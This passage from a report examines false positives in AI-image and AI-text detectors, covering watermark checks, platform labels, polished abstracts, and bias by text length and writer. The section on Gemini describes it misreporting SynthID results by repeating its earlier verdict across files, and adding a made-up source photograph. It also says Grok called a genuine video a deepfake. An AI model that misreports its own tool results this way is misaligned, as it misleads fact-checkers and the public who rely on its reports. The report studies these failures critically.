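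Li and colleagues had adapted the detectors to part of their own collection, which probably improved the results. A detector that was not trained on such material could do worse. It may also have learned an irrelevant difference from its training images, as text classifiers can. Pandey notes that in GenImage, a widely used collection, the real images are JPEG files and the AI-generated ones are PNG files. A detector trained on it could learn to flag any PNG file, including a genuine screenshot. In Chameleon, another collection, every real image is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of 11,170 AI-generated images is, so width alone separates the two groups almost perfectly.

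### The Netanyahu café video

The best-known false positive of the Iran war was a video of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. In March 2026 a rumour spread that an Iranian strike had killed him. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced the rumour. One monitoring tool counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17. Users claimed that a still from his March 12 press briefing showed six fingers on one hand, and concluded that the whole address was AI-generated, but he had five fingers throughout.

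On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café, joking about the rumour and holding up both hands. Users ran it through Hive, which scored it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and posted the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit slightly blurred the background and misled the detector. Hive did not answer their questions, so the cause is unconfirmed. If they are right, the clip had been lightly edited, but it still showed Netanyahu alive in a real café.

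Hive had no false positives on NewsGuard's 15 press photographs, but it evidently had one on a social media video, which differs from a press photograph in format, compression and perhaps editing.

IBTimes UK's *Is Benjamin Netanyahu Still Alive?* reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, labelled the café video "AI-generated" and later "100% deepfake", and that users spread screenshots of the replies. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM describes how Grok and members of the public declared each new piece of footage a deepfake, so Netanyahu lost credibility as he offered more evidence. This was the reverse of the liar's dividend, because Netanyahu wanted people to believe the recording and his opponents gained from the false claim that it was fake.

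Evidence from outside the video confirmed that it was genuine. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero found that the beams and shelves in the video matched those in footage of the café from September 2025. Sceptics had said that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2024. Two researchers at Northwestern University found that the date was in 2026, although their analysis of whether Netanyahu's videos were authentic gave mixed results. GetReal Security, a deepfake-detection company, found no sign of AI in the café video's sound or picture.

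### What a watermark check can establish

The most widely used watermark for images is SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023. Google's generators embed an invisible pattern in each image, and a matching program looks for it later. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports that more than 20 billion items have the watermark. Google added the check to its chatbot Gemini in late 2025. On October 7, 2026, it opened a separate site, SynthID.com, which can recognise images from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to Novak's Gizmodo article *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026).

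Poor picture quality mainly causes watermark checks to miss AI-generated images. In a guide, the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, warns that SynthID may struggle with very compressed or heavily edited files, and gives an example in which it missed a Google-made image photographed on a screen. The check also finds nothing in images from companies that do not use the watermark. When Novak uploaded an image made with Grok, the site reported that it had found no SynthID but that the image might come from one of those companies. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is real.

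A positive result from a working watermark check is much stronger evidence of AI generation than a rating from an appearance-based tool, because a camera does not produce the watermark pattern. Appearance-based tools can be confidently wrong about the same picture. In December 2026, pictures that seemed to show Donald Trump kissing an aide spread online. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, found that ZeroGPT rated the image "93% real", while SynthID.com found a watermark from OpenAI's tools.

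The watermark shows only that an AI tool made or changed the picture, though. Full Fact's *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP’s social media accounts is ‘fictional’* notes that the watermark cannot distinguish a wholly invented scene from a real photograph that someone has only brightened. Over Thanksgiving 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph that many people called fake because it carried the watermark. Khanna explained that he had used AI to obscure family pictures visible in the shot, but, according to Novak, many still did not believe him. The watermark correctly indicated AI editing, but people wrongly took that to mean the photograph was fake.

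Someone could also discredit a genuine photograph on purpose by having an AI tool brighten it slightly, circulating the copy and inviting others to check it for a watermark. The defence would be to find the original file, which would have no watermark.

### When Gemini misreported the check

Many people have checked for SynthID watermarks through Gemini, which adds another possible source of error. According to Google's announcement, Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write its reply. Users see only that reply and may mistake it for the result of the watermark check.

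In July 2026, Schenk reported a fault in Gemini's SynthID check in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He made a picture of a robot with Gemini, photographed himself with a phone, and prepared a short video of each. He then opened four separate Gemini chats. In each, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Two chats began with an authentic file and two with an AI-generated one. In all four, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It therefore wrongly reported a watermark in authentic files that followed AI-generated ones, and missed the watermark in AI-generated files that followed authentic ones.

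Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it also occurred in chats that mixed images with video. Users had little reason to suspect it, because after each question Gemini briefly displayed a notice that it was connecting to the checking tool. A fact-checker who tested a known fake and then a disputed photograph would have received what looked like two independent results. Schenk advised users to start a new chat for every file. On July 16 Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it.

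An earlier case remains unexplained. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to cry during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three checks of the picture through Gemini on the same day. According to the first reply, the picture had signs of Google's AI tools, and another version, in which Levy Armstrong looked composed, was the original. The second reply called the doctored picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. According to the third, SynthID showed that the picture was not made with Google AI.

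The picture was doctored, so none of these replies was a false positive on authentic material. But Google could not reproduce the first result. Gemini may have reported a watermark that did not exist, an error it could also have made with a genuine photograph, or the third check may have missed a real watermark. The public had no easy way to find out at the time, because it could run the check only through Gemini.

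Gemini can also add false details to a correct result. Novak uploaded an AI-generated picture of Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Gemini correctly identified it as AI-generated or edited, but added that someone had inserted the mascot into a real photograph from March 2024. Novak found no such photograph, and when he asked for it, Gemini linked to a different picture. The new SynthID.com avoids some of these problems by returning the result without a chatbot's commentary.

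### Five politicians' images

The check itself may be wrong even when a chatbot makes no mistakes. On October 21, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an investigation of five images that politicians had shared. Google's SynthID detector had classified all five as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

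Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", and the qualification is necessary. A politician accused of posting an AI-generated picture has a reason to deny it. Even an honest denial can be mistaken, because a member of staff or an editing app may have used an AI tool on the picture before the politician posted it. The detector would then be right to find a watermark, even if the scene was genuine. Only the original file and a record of every later edit could rule out such an edit.

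Google's update suggests that the detector got at least some of the five results wrong, since correct results would not have needed a fix. The update does not show what happened to each image, and five flags alone are not enough to calculate a false positive rate.

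## Edited and AI-assisted work

Whether a flag on edited work is an error depends on which of three meanings of "authentic" is used. The word can mean that no model produced the pixels or words, that the scene is real or the ideas belong to the person presenting them, or that the item does not mislead. Most material meets all three definitions or none. A snapshot of a flooded street, for example, contains no AI output, shows a real street and deceives nobody. But if someone posts it under the name of another city, it becomes misleading even though it contains no AI output. An AI illustration with a clear caption is not misleading, even though a model produced it.

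Three common cases split the answers:

| Case | Did a model produce it? | Whose scene or ideas? | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news photograph whose background an AI tool blurred | Partly or wholly | A real scene that the photographer recorded | Only if the blur hides something that matters |
| An essay that a model translated | Every word | The student's | Only if the reader is judging the student's command of the language |
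| A student's own draft that a model polished | Some or most of the wording | The student's | Only if the reader takes the prose to be the student's unaided work |

An edited photograph can be hard to classify because a chatbot asked to blur the background may redraw the whole picture, so that a model has produced every pixel of a real scene. A polished draft is the hardest case, since "polishing" can mean anything from correcting a comma to writing entirely new sentences.

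An institution can settle such cases with a rule. Applicants to the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. An applicant who had a chatbot translate an essay broke that rule even if all the ideas were the applicant's own.

If authentic material must exclude all generative AI, none of the three items qualifies, so a flag on any of them is not a false positive. A teacher or platform that punishes the maker may still be making a mistake. A detector's score is evidence only about whether a model produced the material, but people often act on it as if it also settled the other two questions.

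### Photographs with AI retouching

In their test of five detectors, Blachez and colleagues also made a lightly edited copy of each of their 15 war photographs. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary elements in the background. The table sets the results beside those for the copies that they had altered to change the meaning:

| Detector | Lightly retouched photographs flagged | Photographs with changed meaning flagged |
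|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 13 of 15 (87%) | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 12 of 15 (80%) | 14 of 15 |
| Hive | 4 of 15 (27%) | unclear |
| Sightengine | 4 of 15 (27%) | 5 of 15 |

The five tools together flagged 47 of 75 retouched copies and 10 of 75 untouched originals. None of the four tools with clear results separated harmless edits from deceptive ones. ScamAI flagged more of the retouched photographs than of the photographs with invented missiles and smoke, and Sightengine passed most photographs of both kinds.

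ScamAI and Sightengine chose to detect different things. Dennis Ng of ScamAI said that its model classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if it finds any AI filter, because even a minor enhancement leaves a trace. David Lissmyr, Sightengine's founder, said that the company's base model is meant to detect images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited, and that other models handle lighter edits. Someone who uploads the same picture to both sites can get contradictory verdicts with no explanation of the difference.

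Blachez and colleagues call the minor edits cosmetic and warn that flagging them gives people a false reason to dismiss real evidence. That is probably true of the lighting change. It is less clearly true of the blur, because the instruction let a chatbot decide which parts of a war photograph were unnecessary, and an investigator could need to see a blurred bystander or vehicle.

### Labels from a file's edit record

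Social media platforms also label pictures, often without examining the pixels. Photoshop and some other programs attach a record of a file's origin and edits, called Content Credentials, which they can sign cryptographically. A platform can read the record and add a label automatically.

Meta, which owns Instagram, began using a "Made with AI" label in May 2024. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledges that the label appeared even on content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a real photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that received the label after the photographer removed a speck of dust with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Photoshop.

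The same edit could go unlabeled if the file lacked the record. When PetaPixel pasted a picture edited with Generative Fill into a new document and saved it again, Instagram did not label it. PetaPixel's opinion piece *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) says that removing a bin with Photoshop's Generative Fill triggers the label, but removing it with Content-Aware Fill does not. Another Adobe tool, Generative Remove, used AI but did not trigger the label at the time. Adobe told PetaPixel that it would attach credentials automatically once the tool left early access (*This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’*, 2024).

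Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the label as literally accurate. According to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*, he said that people were doing "benign things in Photoshop that are technically using AI" and that Instagram was respecting the mark in the file. Meta still dropped the wording within weeks, conceding that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Meta moved the label into the post's menu when it detected only AI editing, but kept it visible on AI-generated content.

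*Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít's article for a Czech technology site, describes how X can label an unedited photograph from a Google Pixel phone as made with the help of AI. Phones routinely merge several exposures, reduce noise and sharpen detail, and Vít argues that platforms turn a detailed record of this processing into a brief verdict. A label would be useful, though, when a phone's generative zoom changes the letters on a licence plate, because the picture can mislead people even though nobody edited it.

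The problem returned in 2026. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, describes "AI Content" labels on photographs whose owners had only used the design tool Canva to remove the background, while AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the cause was the files' metadata, a detector or something else.

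On December 2, 2026, Meta introduced a penalty for unlabelled AI content. An older Meta help page had required labels on realistic AI video and audio but not on images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that people must now label realistic AI images too, and that Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled posts it detects. Images with minimal edits are exempt. The exemption focuses the rule more closely on content that misleads people, but Meta now has to distinguish minimal from substantial edits automatically. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives.

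A creator who loses reach can either declare the post AI-generated or ask for a review. If the review is slow, a photographer may find it easier to falsely label a real picture as AI-generated.

### Abstracts polished by a model

The most detailed evidence on AI-assisted text comes from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Its four researchers took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. The language model Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each. It polished the abstract alone, polished it with the full article for context, and wrote a fresh abstract from the article. The researchers then ran everything through Pangram and GPTZero with a threshold of 0.5. The share of abstracts flagged was:

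| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished, abstract only | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Polished, with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New, from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The paper treats the abstract-only polish as a stand-in for the kind of AI help that university guidelines allow, but the instruction to Gemini was broader. It asked the model to rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, and it did not mention grammar. The researchers acknowledge that this is closer to light rewriting than to correction. A student who asks a chatbot only to fix spelling may therefore run a much lower risk than 64%, but the experiment did not test this.

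The researchers do not know which authors used AI, so no one can say how many of the flags on the recent originals were errors. They present the 14.9% and 8.9% as inconsistent with the companies' claims of false positive rates below 1%, but that does not follow. If Pangram flags 64% of polished abstracts and no untouched ones, it would flag 14.9% of the originals when about 23% of authors had polished theirs in this way.

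The rates for recent abstracts also differed sharply by discipline:

| Discipline, 2023–25 | Originals flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Polished, abstract only, flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–2015, so the traditional style of these fields is not enough to explain the gap. More AI use by recent authors would explain it, and so would human authors picking up the vocabulary of chatbots. The old abstracts may also have been in the detectors' training data.

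The researchers finally put every version through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged at most 4% of the AI versions, including those that Gemini had written from scratch. The team did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so some may have been unusable. Still, a student who has a chatbot write an essay and then disguises it could be less likely to be flagged than one who openly uses a chatbot to polish a draft. Honest students also have a reason to use a humanizer, because it cut the share of polished 2013–2015 abstracts that Pangram flagged from 64% to 3%.

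### "Mixed" verdicts

A detector with more than two verdicts could in principle distinguish text that AI helped a person write from text that AI wrote. GPTZero's categories do this only in part, because "AI written" includes human text that an AI has rewritten, as Isley and colleagues explain. A student's draft that a chatbot has thoroughly polished can therefore receive the same verdict as an essay that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request. Since version 3.0, Pangram has had labels for light and moderate AI assistance. The experiment with abstracts used a later version but reduced its output to a single score, so the results do not show how often those labels would have been right.

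Finer verdicts also produce more errors on purely human text. The admissions essays from before ChatGPT had much effect give the FPR per essay under different rules:

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
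| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Most of GPTZero's roughly tenfold rise comes from the "mixed" verdicts, and the rest comes from accepting lower confidence. The mixed verdicts probably contribute so much because finding an AI passage inside a human essay means judging shorter stretches of text, on which detectors make more errors.

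An institution that ignores "mixed" verdicts avoids these errors but lets partial AI use through. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero classified 29.4% of essays as "AI" with high confidence, while the loosest rule flagged 53.7%. Before ChatGPT, the looser rule added only about one percentage point, so most of the 24 points it added in 2025 probably reflect real AI use. The programme also banned partial use, so the strict rule missed many essays that broke the programme's policy.

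### Correct detection, wrong conclusion

Ng and Mosseri both defend flags on edited work as correct detections, because a model did change the picture and the tool detected the change. On this view, the fault lies with a school that forbids harmless help, or with readers who think any use of AI is fraud. The abstracts support the factual part of the argument. Pangram separated untouched 2013–2015 abstracts from AI-polished ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and GPTZero did so with 0.92, so both detected real changes the model had made to the wording.

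The paper shows that the same scores support two opposite accounts of Pangram's errors. If the polished abstracts count as AI text, Pangram's error was missing 36% of the older ones. The concern is instead the 64% it flagged if they count as human work with some help. The paper warns against putting the two figures in one table of errors, because they depend on labelling the same text differently. Better calibration would not settle the matter. With its threshold raised from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged about 80% of the polished recent abstracts, and a threshold high enough to pass them would also pass much of the text written entirely by a model.

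People read an AI flag as a judgment about more than wording. A viewer who sees "Made with AI" under a photograph of a tower will probably conclude that the tower or the view is invented, and a teacher who sees a high AI score will suspect that the student did not do the work. Meta's retreat from its first label is evidence that users read it this way. The admissions experiment suggests that suspicion alone can lower a rating. After Isley and colleagues accounted for essay quality, each step up a six-point scale of suspected AI use lowered an officer's rating by about a tenth of a point, while GPTZero's classification of the essay made no detectable difference. Only five officers took part, but a person who wrote unaided and merely sounded like a chatbot would have had their rating lowered by the same amount.

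The defence is right that polished text should not count as a false positive, since that would make detectors look worse at recognising human writing than they are. But this does not excuse reporting only a single score or a two-word label. The companies that publish them know how people use them, and a true statement can still mislead. A more useful report would describe what the model did. Adobe compares its edit records to a nutrition label, and a viewer who could read "removed a speck of dust" would have no reason to doubt the Galata Tower photograph. A detector that has only the finished text cannot provide that description, because a model can produce the same sentence by polishing someone's draft or by inventing it.

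## Why false positive rates differ by text length, genre and writer

A false positive rate depends on the detector, the threshold and the kind of text. OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector flagged 1.7% of about 60,000 Reddit posts in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), but 93% of academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT in *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). Both studies used a threshold of 0.5. They may have used different sizes of the model, but most of the gap probably comes from the writing.

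### Short texts

Many simple detectors give every token a score, such as how predictable it was, and average the scores. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, just as ten coin tosses come up at least 70% heads about one time in six, but 200 tosses almost never do. So even if human writing has the same average score at every length, short human passages will score above a fixed threshold by chance more often than long ones.

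Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, turn this into a formula. If a threshold gives a chosen FPR at length n₀, then at length n:

FPR = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

Here z is how far the threshold lies above the average human score at length n₀, in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so 1 − Φ(x) is the share above it. For an FPR of 1%, z is 2.33. Halving the length multiplies that distance by √½, or about 0.71, so the threshold is then 1.64 standard deviations above the human average and about 5% of human passages exceed it.

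| Length of the text | FPR if the target was 1% | FPR if the target was 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 1% | 5% |
| Half | 5% | 12% |
| A quarter | 12% | 21% |
| A twentieth | 30% | 36% |

Janga and Zhan checked the formula on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. They set each detector's threshold on passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, with a target of 5%, and then applied it to shorter passages. One detector was Binoculars. Another, log-likelihood, is the average log-probability that GPT-2 gives a text's tokens, and it flags text that the model finds likely. The share of human passages flagged was:

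| Tokens | Formula | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |

Binoculars roughly follows Janga and Zhan's formula because human text had the same average score, 0.899, at every length. The average log-likelihood score of human text, however, was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at ten, because a model has little context for predicting the first words of a passage. Short human text therefore looks less like AI output on this measure than long human text. Scores at ten tokens had a standard deviation of 1.37, so the threshold of about −2.77 was almost two standard deviations above their average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.4% of human passages would be above the threshold, but the detector flagged 1.0%. The full version of the formula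 has an extra term for a change in the average score with length.

Length may not explain all of the rise in Binoculars' false positive rate. Few of the news articles were 200 tokens long, so news made up 2.5% of the human passages at that length, compared with a third at every shorter length. The threshold was therefore set on a different mix of genres than it was tested on. That could be why Binoculars flagged more human passages at 100 tokens than at 50, which the formula does not predict.

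Log-likelihood has a low false positive rate on short text, but it does not detect AI text well. When Janga and Zhan reset its threshold to allow about 5% false positives on ten-token passages, it flagged 4.8% of the human passages and 3.7% of the AI ones. Binoculars did better, but it caught only 10.5% of the AI passages at ten tokens and 59% at 200.

A second formula gives the number of tokens a detector needs to reach a given detection rate and FPR. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average human and AI scores per token, so if the gap halves, the text must be four times as long. For log-likelihood, Janga and Zhan estimate that catching 80% of AI text at an FPR of 5% would take about 1,100 tokens, or around 800 words. Commercial detectors need much less text, but they also made more errors on the shortest passages in Jabarian and Imas's test.

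### Calibrating by length and declining to judge

The remedy for this drift is to compare a text with human texts of the same length. Janga and Zhan use a measure called a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of human passages that score at least as high as the text) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of human passages in the calibration set for that length. If m is 999 and seven of those passages score at least as high as the text, p is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. A detector with a target FPR of 1% would flag the text, but one with a target of 0.5% would not.

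If a person wrote the text and it is the same kind of writing as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any distribution of scores. Binoculars' scores for human text do not follow a bell curve, and thresholds based on one gave an FPR of 1.1% to 3.2% when the target was 5%. With conformal calibration at each length, the FPR averaged between 4.9% and 5.0% for all three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested, at every length, over 300 random splits of the data.

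The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular calibration set can still give a threshold that is too low or too high. In a simulation with a target of 1%, calibration sets of 100 human passages produced FPRs from 0.02% to 3.7%, while sets of 1,000 produced 0.5% to 1.8%. The length bands also have to be narrow, because the FPR can vary within a band. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues used bands 100 tokens wide by default. When Janga and Zhan put all passages of 10 to 100 tokens into one band, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the ten-token human passages and 1.4% of the 100-token ones.

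Calibration controls false positives, but short texts still carry little information. Janga and Zhan therefore have the detector abstain at some lengths. For each length, they estimate the share of AI text that the calibrated detector catches, and if even an optimistic estimate is below a chosen minimum, the detector gives no verdict. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars could give verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. Because the rule depends on a text's length and not its score, it does not affect the FPR among the texts the detector judges.

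According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin raised the minimum length for a verdict from 150 to 300 words within two months of launching its detector. It also began marking scores below 20% with an asterisk, because it had found more false positives in that range.

### Genre and working conditions

The conformal guarantee also fails when the text is a different kind of writing from the calibration set. Janga and Zhan calibrated a log-likelihood detector on a mixed pool of encyclopedia articles, news and reviews. At 50 tokens, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of the human passages overall, close to its target. But it flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages, about 16 times the 0.8% rate for news.

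Calibrating a detector separately for each genre would even out its false positive rates, but it takes a lot of text. Five length bands, four genres and two groups of writers make 40 combinations, which would need 40,000 human texts at 1,000 each. A school would also have to know which group a writer belongs to. Setting a higher threshold for students with a different first language could equalise the false positive rates, but the school would miss more AI text from those students.

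Detectors that look for predictable wording risk flagging human writing in genres with fixed conventions. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because of their formal and formulaic style. It also cites tests of medical informatics manuscripts in which the false positive rate reached about 8% for some types of journal. Flag rates for recent abstracts also differ widely between disciplines, but this is weaker evidence because some of those authors had probably used AI.

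*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open detectors on essays, blogs, news articles and short messages, with AI versions of each. One detector, Desklib, had an F1 score of 0.92 on essays by native English speakers, 0.86 on essays by English learners, about 0.75 on blogs, 0.33 on Singaporean colloquial English and 0.14 on slang-heavy "GenZ" sentences. Its score varied far more with the kind of text than with the writer's first language, although the informal texts were also much shorter. The paper doesn't make clear whether its precision and recall refer to human or AI text, so they cannot be converted into false positive rates. Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly.

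The instructions a writer receives may also matter. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) argues that strict briefs, editors' rules and website templates push human writing towards the regularity that detectors associate with AI. His main experiment varied the brief but used only AI text in Russian. The change affected all four scoring methods, lowering the scores from three and raising the score from the other. In a separate check, removing only the emphasis markers, such as bold type, changed a confident verdict of "AI" to "human" for every model he could test. These results do not give an FPR, but they suggest that two people writing about the same subject under different house rules could get different verdicts.

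### English learners

The best-known evidence of bias against a group of writers is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and 5.2% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

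Liang and colleagues proposed low perplexity as the cause, since people who write in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and sentence patterns. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker, the average share flagged fell to 11.8%. Having it simplify the American essays raised the share from 5.2% to 56.7%.

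The result for the revised TOEFL essays is stronger than the one for the simplified American essays. The detectors flagged the revised TOEFL essays less often even though they contained AI wording, so vocabulary must have mattered. The simplified American essays also contained AI wording, so the detectors may have correctly flagged some of them.

Other differences between the two groups of essays could also explain the results. The writers differed in age and had different tasks, and the essays came from different collections. Turnitin points out that all of the TOEFL essays were under 150 words, and some detectors have a higher FPR on texts that short, whoever wrote them. Liang and colleagues call their samples small, and most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a model that was then four years old. The study is good evidence that the free detectors of early 2023 were unsafe for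 judging these students, but it cannot show how detectors behave today.

Turnitin was not among the seven. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told The Markup in *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) that the company had trained its detector on writing by multilingual students and that it therefore should not have this bias. Adamson, a Turnitin scientist, later described the company's own test in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. The test used up to 2,000 texts for each combination of text length and writer group. On texts of 300 words or more, the FPR was slightly above 1% for both native speakers and learners, and the difference between them was small and not statistically significant. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the FPR was significantly above 1%.

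So Chechitelli's expectation held only for the lengths that Turnitin now accepts. Even there, the test could not rule out a modest gap between learners and native speakers. If 1% of the native speakers' texts were false positives, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points with 2,000 texts in each group. Also, most of the learners' texts were short school essays, because the company had no comparable collection of full-length university work.

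*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), the largest independent test, ran 16 open detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Twelve detectors gave the learners' essays a higher average score for being AI-generated than other pupils' essays. In a statistical model that also included each essay's length and perplexity, the effect of being a learner was usually small. Only four detectors showed an effect that was both statistically significant and responsible for at least 5% of the variation the model explained.

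The three detectors with the largest gaps between learners and other pupils were also poor at telling human essays from AI ones, with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.48 and 0.26 on a matched set. Desklib had an AUROC of 0.994 and almost no gap. Across all 16 detectors, better ones tended to be less biased, with a correlation of about −0.49.

Stowe and colleagues also found that the problem was concentrated among non-White learners. Seven detectors flagged their essays significantly more often than other pupils' essays, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast. The study had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a gap of the same size would more often reach significance in the larger group. Most detectors falsely flagged Asian and Pacific Islander pupils more often and Black pupils less often, which does not fit a simple pattern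 of bias against minorities. Many of the detectors were also less likely to flag pupils from poorer families.

Replacing the detectors with people might not help. Three expert readers judged samples of the same essays, mixed with AI-generated ones, and showed no significant bias against any group. But they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing, and each read only a few hundred texts.

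### Current commercial detectors

Companies report much lower rates than the detectors of 2023 had. Pangram tested its detector on 25,021 texts by non-native writers:

| Collection | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | 3,907 | 0% |
| ICNALE | 5,600 | 0.018% |
| PELIC | 15,423 | 0.045% |
| Liang's TOEFL essays | 91 | 0% |
| Total | 25,021 | 0.032% |

There were eight false positives in total, a rate Pangram describes as not significantly higher than its general FPR of 0.01%. But if the general rate is exact, a sample this large should produce only two or three errors, and eight or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The detector may therefore flag non-native writers about three times as often as others, a difference of about two texts in 10,000. The rate for non-native writers is still far below the 2023 average of 61%.

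*AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content*, by Copyleaks, reports 99.84% accuracy and a false positive rate under 1% on non-native English. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Anh Do, who runs an education technology company and is critical of detectors, also mentions a test of 160 genuine student assignments that produced no false positives. That result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.9%.

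These results deserve weight because a detector that flagged most learners' essays could not produce them. Many open detectors also did badly on a collection that includes the ELLIPSE pupils' essays. The main weakness is that three of the companies tested their own products. Pangram says it kept the four collections out of its training data, which is the right precaution, but outsiders cannot check this. A low FPR on short timed essays also may not hold for other kinds of writing, such as a doctoral student's thesis chapter or a job application.

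### Professionally edited manuscripts

Comparing groups of writers mixes the effect of language with other differences, such as subject and age. Park and colleagues avoided this by comparing each document before and after a professional editor had corrected it. Wordvice, a company that sells English editing, supplied both versions of 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2025, mostly academic papers and application essays. The company let its editors restructure sentences and replace words but forbade them to use AI for rewriting.

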